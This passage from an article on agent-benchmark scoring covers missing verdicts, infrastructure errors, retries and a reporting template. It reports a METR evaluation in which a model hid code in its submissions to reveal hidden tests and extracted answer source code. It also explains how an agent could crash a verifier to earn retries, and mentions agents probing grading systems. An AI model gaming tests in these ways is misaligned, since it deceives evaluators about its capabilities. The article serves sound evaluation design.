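These bounds allow for missing verdicts, but not for wrong verdicts or the luck involved in testing only 100 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 69% for 60 passes and 66% to 82% for 75 passes, so a cautious range that allows for both missing verdicts and luck is 50% to 82%. More runs would reduce the effect of luck, but the 15-point gap between the bounds would remain if the same share of checks still returned no verdict.

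When few verdicts are missing, the bounds can show that they hardly affect the result. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), one of 720 runs on SWE-bench tasks ended without a valid verdict. As they had planned for such cases, the researchers calculated their results twice, counting that run once as a failure and once as a success. The choice changed the measured difference between groups by only 0.42 percentage points.

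Missing measures can also distort a score that combines several measures of one run. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for harnesses that generate long videos, leaves out missing measures and reweights the rest. In its worked example, a video scores 64 when two of its four quality measures are available and 80 when none are, because then only its completeness counts. The benchmark's rules therefore call for listing the available measures beside each score.

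### How dropping runs biases a score

Suppose the 100 runs cover 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. The hard tasks need more memory, and all 15 crashes happen there:

| Tasks | Pass | Fail | Inconclusive | Pass rate without inconclusive runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 46 | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| 50 hard | 14 | 21 | 15 | 40% |
| All | 60 | 25 | 15 | 70.6% |

Hard tasks make up half of the benchmark but only 35 of the 85 remaining runs, which raises the score. Giving hard tasks half the weight lowers it to 66%. That still assumes that the crashed runs would have passed as often as the other runs on hard tasks. If faulty code caused the crashes, the correct figure is closer to 60%.

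Dropping inconclusive runs can rank the weaker of two agents first. Suppose agent A passes 60 runs and fails 40, while agent B passes 45, fails 25 and leaves 30 inconclusive. Without the inconclusive runs, B scores 64.3% and A scores 60%. But B's score could be anywhere from 45% to 75%, depending on how many of the inconclusive runs would have passed, so either agent could be better.

Missing scores are often spread unevenly across configurations. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares many agent configurations on four tasks and reports that 19.3% of runs produced no score because the agent ran out of budget. On three of the tasks, some configurations finished every run and others finished none. An average over finished runs would leave out the configurations that finished none.

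*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use tools for jobs such as issuing refunds. In one of the paper's additional experiments, infrastructure failures left 194 of 1,980 planned runs without a score, 184 of them in the two configurations that used a Qwen model. The researchers compared conditions only on cases with a complete set of results. Only one base task qualified for each Qwen configuration, so they reported coverage but not accuracy for those two configurations.

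Comparing agents on the same completed cases removes differences in the mix of tasks, but those cases may not represent the whole benchmark. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) examined comparisons that stop after part of a benchmark. Selections containing a quarter of the SWE-bench Lite tasks lacked at least one required group of tasks 99.96% of the time. The paper recommends reporting unresolved comparisons separately, because accuracy on the resolved ones alone can make an incomplete evaluation look finished.

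### When a pass is disputed

Sometimes the verifier works and returns "pass", but the agent cheated. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same harness. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

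METR was measuring the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators estimate the human time for each task, then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time and find the point where it falls to 50%.

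The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The middle figure is no more reliable, because discarding the runs left no data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce. When METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more. If an agent passes nearly all the short tasks, the few long ones determine where the curve reaches 50%.

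METR judged the model using other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

When an agent cheats, the check has still produced a result, but people may disagree about how to count it. If the score is meant to show whether the agent did the task as instructed, the run is a failure. If it is meant to show what the agent could have done honestly, the run leaves that unknown, and counting it first as a failure and then as a success gives the lowest and highest possible scores. A harness should record such a run as "tests passed, cheating detected" and keep it separate from the inconclusive runs. If the run were discarded, an agent would lose nothing by cheating on tasks it would otherwise fail.

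### How benchmarks handle infrastructure errors

Most benchmark rules are meant to avoid penalizing the agent for faults outside its control. They differ in how they handle the missing results and in which faults they count as the agent's.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied why agents fail on Terminal-Bench. They kept only trials that ended in a pass, a wrong result or an agent timeout. They excluded the rest, about 27% of the original trials, as infrastructure errors such as provider interruptions, failed logins and crashed sandboxes.

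With 27% of results missing, an agent that passed 60% of the remaining trials could have a score anywhere between 44% and 71% over all the trials. The true uncertainty may be much smaller. A failed login before the agent starts has nothing to do with the quality of its work, so dropping that trial does little harm if the task has others. A sandbox crash while running the agent's code is more likely to reflect the agent's work. To tell how much the missing results matter, a reader would need them broken down by cause, agent and task.

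Buchanan and colleagues kept timeouts in their results. The verifier graded whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. For instance, an agent may have repaired `average([])` and still be checking its work when the time runs out. Recording every timeout as a failure would miss such cases. Dropping every timeout would be worse, because more than half of the failed trials on the revised benchmark ended in a timeout, and the weakest agents timed out more often than they finished with a wrong answer.

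A score also depends on the time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's baseline harness. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time, the gap largely closed. Researchers should therefore publish the limit with the score, since a timeout may mean only that the agent was slow.

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) start agents from work that another agent wrongly submitted as complete. They never record a verifier error as a task failure. If the verifier breaks after the agent has finished, they rerun it on the saved result, and they repeat the whole run only when that isn't possible. This order is sensible because repeating the whole run gives the agent a second chance at the task.

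The rule also guarded against mistakes in choosing starting points, all of which had to fail the tests. If Li and colleagues had counted a broken verifier as a fail, they might have included finished work as a starting point and then scored agents on how well they repaired it.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make programs faster, leaves no gaps in its results. The evaluators continued interrupted runs or started new ones until each of eight agents had three scored runs on each of 32 tasks, or 768 in total. Another 349 runs received no score because of interruptions, verifier faults or unexplained errors, including 215 in which the connection to the model failed even after retries.

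Replacing interrupted runs preserves the mix of tasks, but it can bias the score if long runs are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose an agent finds a quick, correct solution in half of its attempts and spends hours on a wrong one in the other half. If outages interrupt 40% of the long attempts and none of the short ones, the agent will pass 62.5% of completed runs instead of 50%. Resuming the interrupted runs avoids this bias because the agent keeps the work it has already done.

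*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on repairing servers, networks and storage systems, has the strictest rule. If the environment fails before the agent starts, the evaluators repeat the attempt. Once the agent has started, they score every attempt. If the agent leaves the environment too damaged for the verifier to run, they report the attempt as "uncovered" and give it zero.

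The table compares these rules with the one that Lin and colleagues used in their main benchmark, SafeActBench:

| Benchmark | Fault outside the agent | Agent runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (failure analysis) | Leave out the trial | Grade what the agent left |
| SWE-Residual | Repeat the check or, failing that, the run | Failure if the task is unsolved |
| Accelerate Bench | Continue or replace the run | Failure |
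| SafeActBench | Retry a limited number of times, then leave unscored | Failure |
| InfraBench | Repeat if the agent had not started | Grade what the agent left |

Lin and colleagues also report *coverage*, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. Coverage was 100% in their main evaluation and 99.5% in further experiments, where 2,062 of 2,073 runs had a score. The unscored runs could change the overall rate in those experiments by about half a percentage point at most. When they compared harnesses, they counted unscored runs as unsuccessful.

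### Why a broken environment should not earn a retry

If evaluators drop or repeat every run they can't check, an agent can raise its score by preventing the check. Suppose an agent would pass 60 of 100 tasks and fail 40. If it crashes the verifier on 20 of those 40 and the evaluators drop those runs, its score rises from 60% to 75%. If they repeat the runs instead, the agent gets another chance at each of the 20 tasks. An agent with a 30% chance of passing a task has about a 66% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

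None of the benchmarks compared here reports an agent that broke its environment to earn a retry. But Gao and colleagues flagged 27 commands as risky in their audit, and 22 of them, from eight of the 18 configurations, probed the grading system. Wrong code is also more likely than correct code to crash a check by accident.

InfraBench scores inconclusive runs as zero, which removes an agent's incentive to make a run impossible to check but sometimes penalises the agent for a real hardware fault. With 36 attempts per configuration, one such zero lowers the average by at most 2.8 points. Evaluators of coding agents can often be more precise, because the comparison with the original code described earlier helps to show whether the agent caused a crash. For runs where the cause remains unclear, using the lowest possible score as the main result also removes that incentive, because an uncheckable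 run can't raise the score.

Evaluators should test time and memory limits before blaming an agent for exceeding them. Accelerate Bench counts running out of memory as the agent's failure, which is fair only if a correct solution fits within the limit. Buchanan and colleagues found environment problems in eight of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, including limits too tight for the reference solution or the verifier. They raised those limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution needed.

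Retries need a limit even when the fault is real, because some faults never clear and each attempt costs money. Evaluators must also avoid retrying ordinary failures. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) warns that repeating runs that gave poor answers turns an evaluation into a search for the best of several attempts. The benchmark's harness retries only infrastructure failures, records the number of attempts and the reasons, and reports results with and without retries.

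Limiting retries reduces how much a score is inflated when the harness mistakes an agent's failures for infrastructure faults, but doesn't eliminate the inflation. If an agent passes 30% of runs and the harness misclassifies half of its failures this way, one retry for each misclassified run raises the score to 40.5%, and unlimited retries raise it to about 46%. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of retried runs to see whether the agent caused the fault.

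### A reporting template

The following report covers the 100 runs from the first example. It uses the reasons from the verdict record described earlier and assumes a limit of three repeats after an environment fault.

```yaml
planned_runs: 100
time_limit: 30 minutes per run
pass: 60
fail: 25
  wrong behaviour: 16
  tests can't start: 2
  time limit reached: 3
  tests passed, cheating detected: 4
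inconclusive: 15
  environment failed: 7
  runs disagree: 3
  requirement not stated: 5

coverage: 85%
score_bounds: 60% to 75%
pass_rate_without_inconclusive_runs: 70.6%
score_bounds_if_cheating_counts_as_pass: 64% to 79%

environment_faults: 18 runs affected
  settled by repeats: 11 (6 pass, 5 fail)
  unsettled after three repeats: 7
  score_bounds_without_repeats: 54% to 80%

human_rulings: 8 disputed failures referred
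  changed to pass: 2
  fail upheld: 1
  still undecided: 5
random_passes_reviewed: 10
  changed to fail: 0
```

The counts by reason show where more work would narrow the range. Here, repairing the test machine could settle up to seven runs, and five more can't be settled until a maintainer decides what the request requires.

The bounds without repeats show how much the retries contributed. Evaluators should choose the retry limit and the rule for which runs to count before they see any scores. Accelerate Bench counts only the three most recent eligible runs for each agent and task, so 65 valid runs were left out regardless of their scores.

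Reviewing only failed runs can raise a score but never lower it, so the template also includes a random sample of passes. If a reviewer finds a wrong test that nobody can correct, the evaluators should remove the task for all agents, since removing it only for the agents that failed it would change the ranking.

A comparison of several agents needs one such report per agent, with the same limits and rules for all of them. It should also include a file listing the result and the reason for it in every run, so that readers who would treat cheating or timeouts differently can recalculate the scores.
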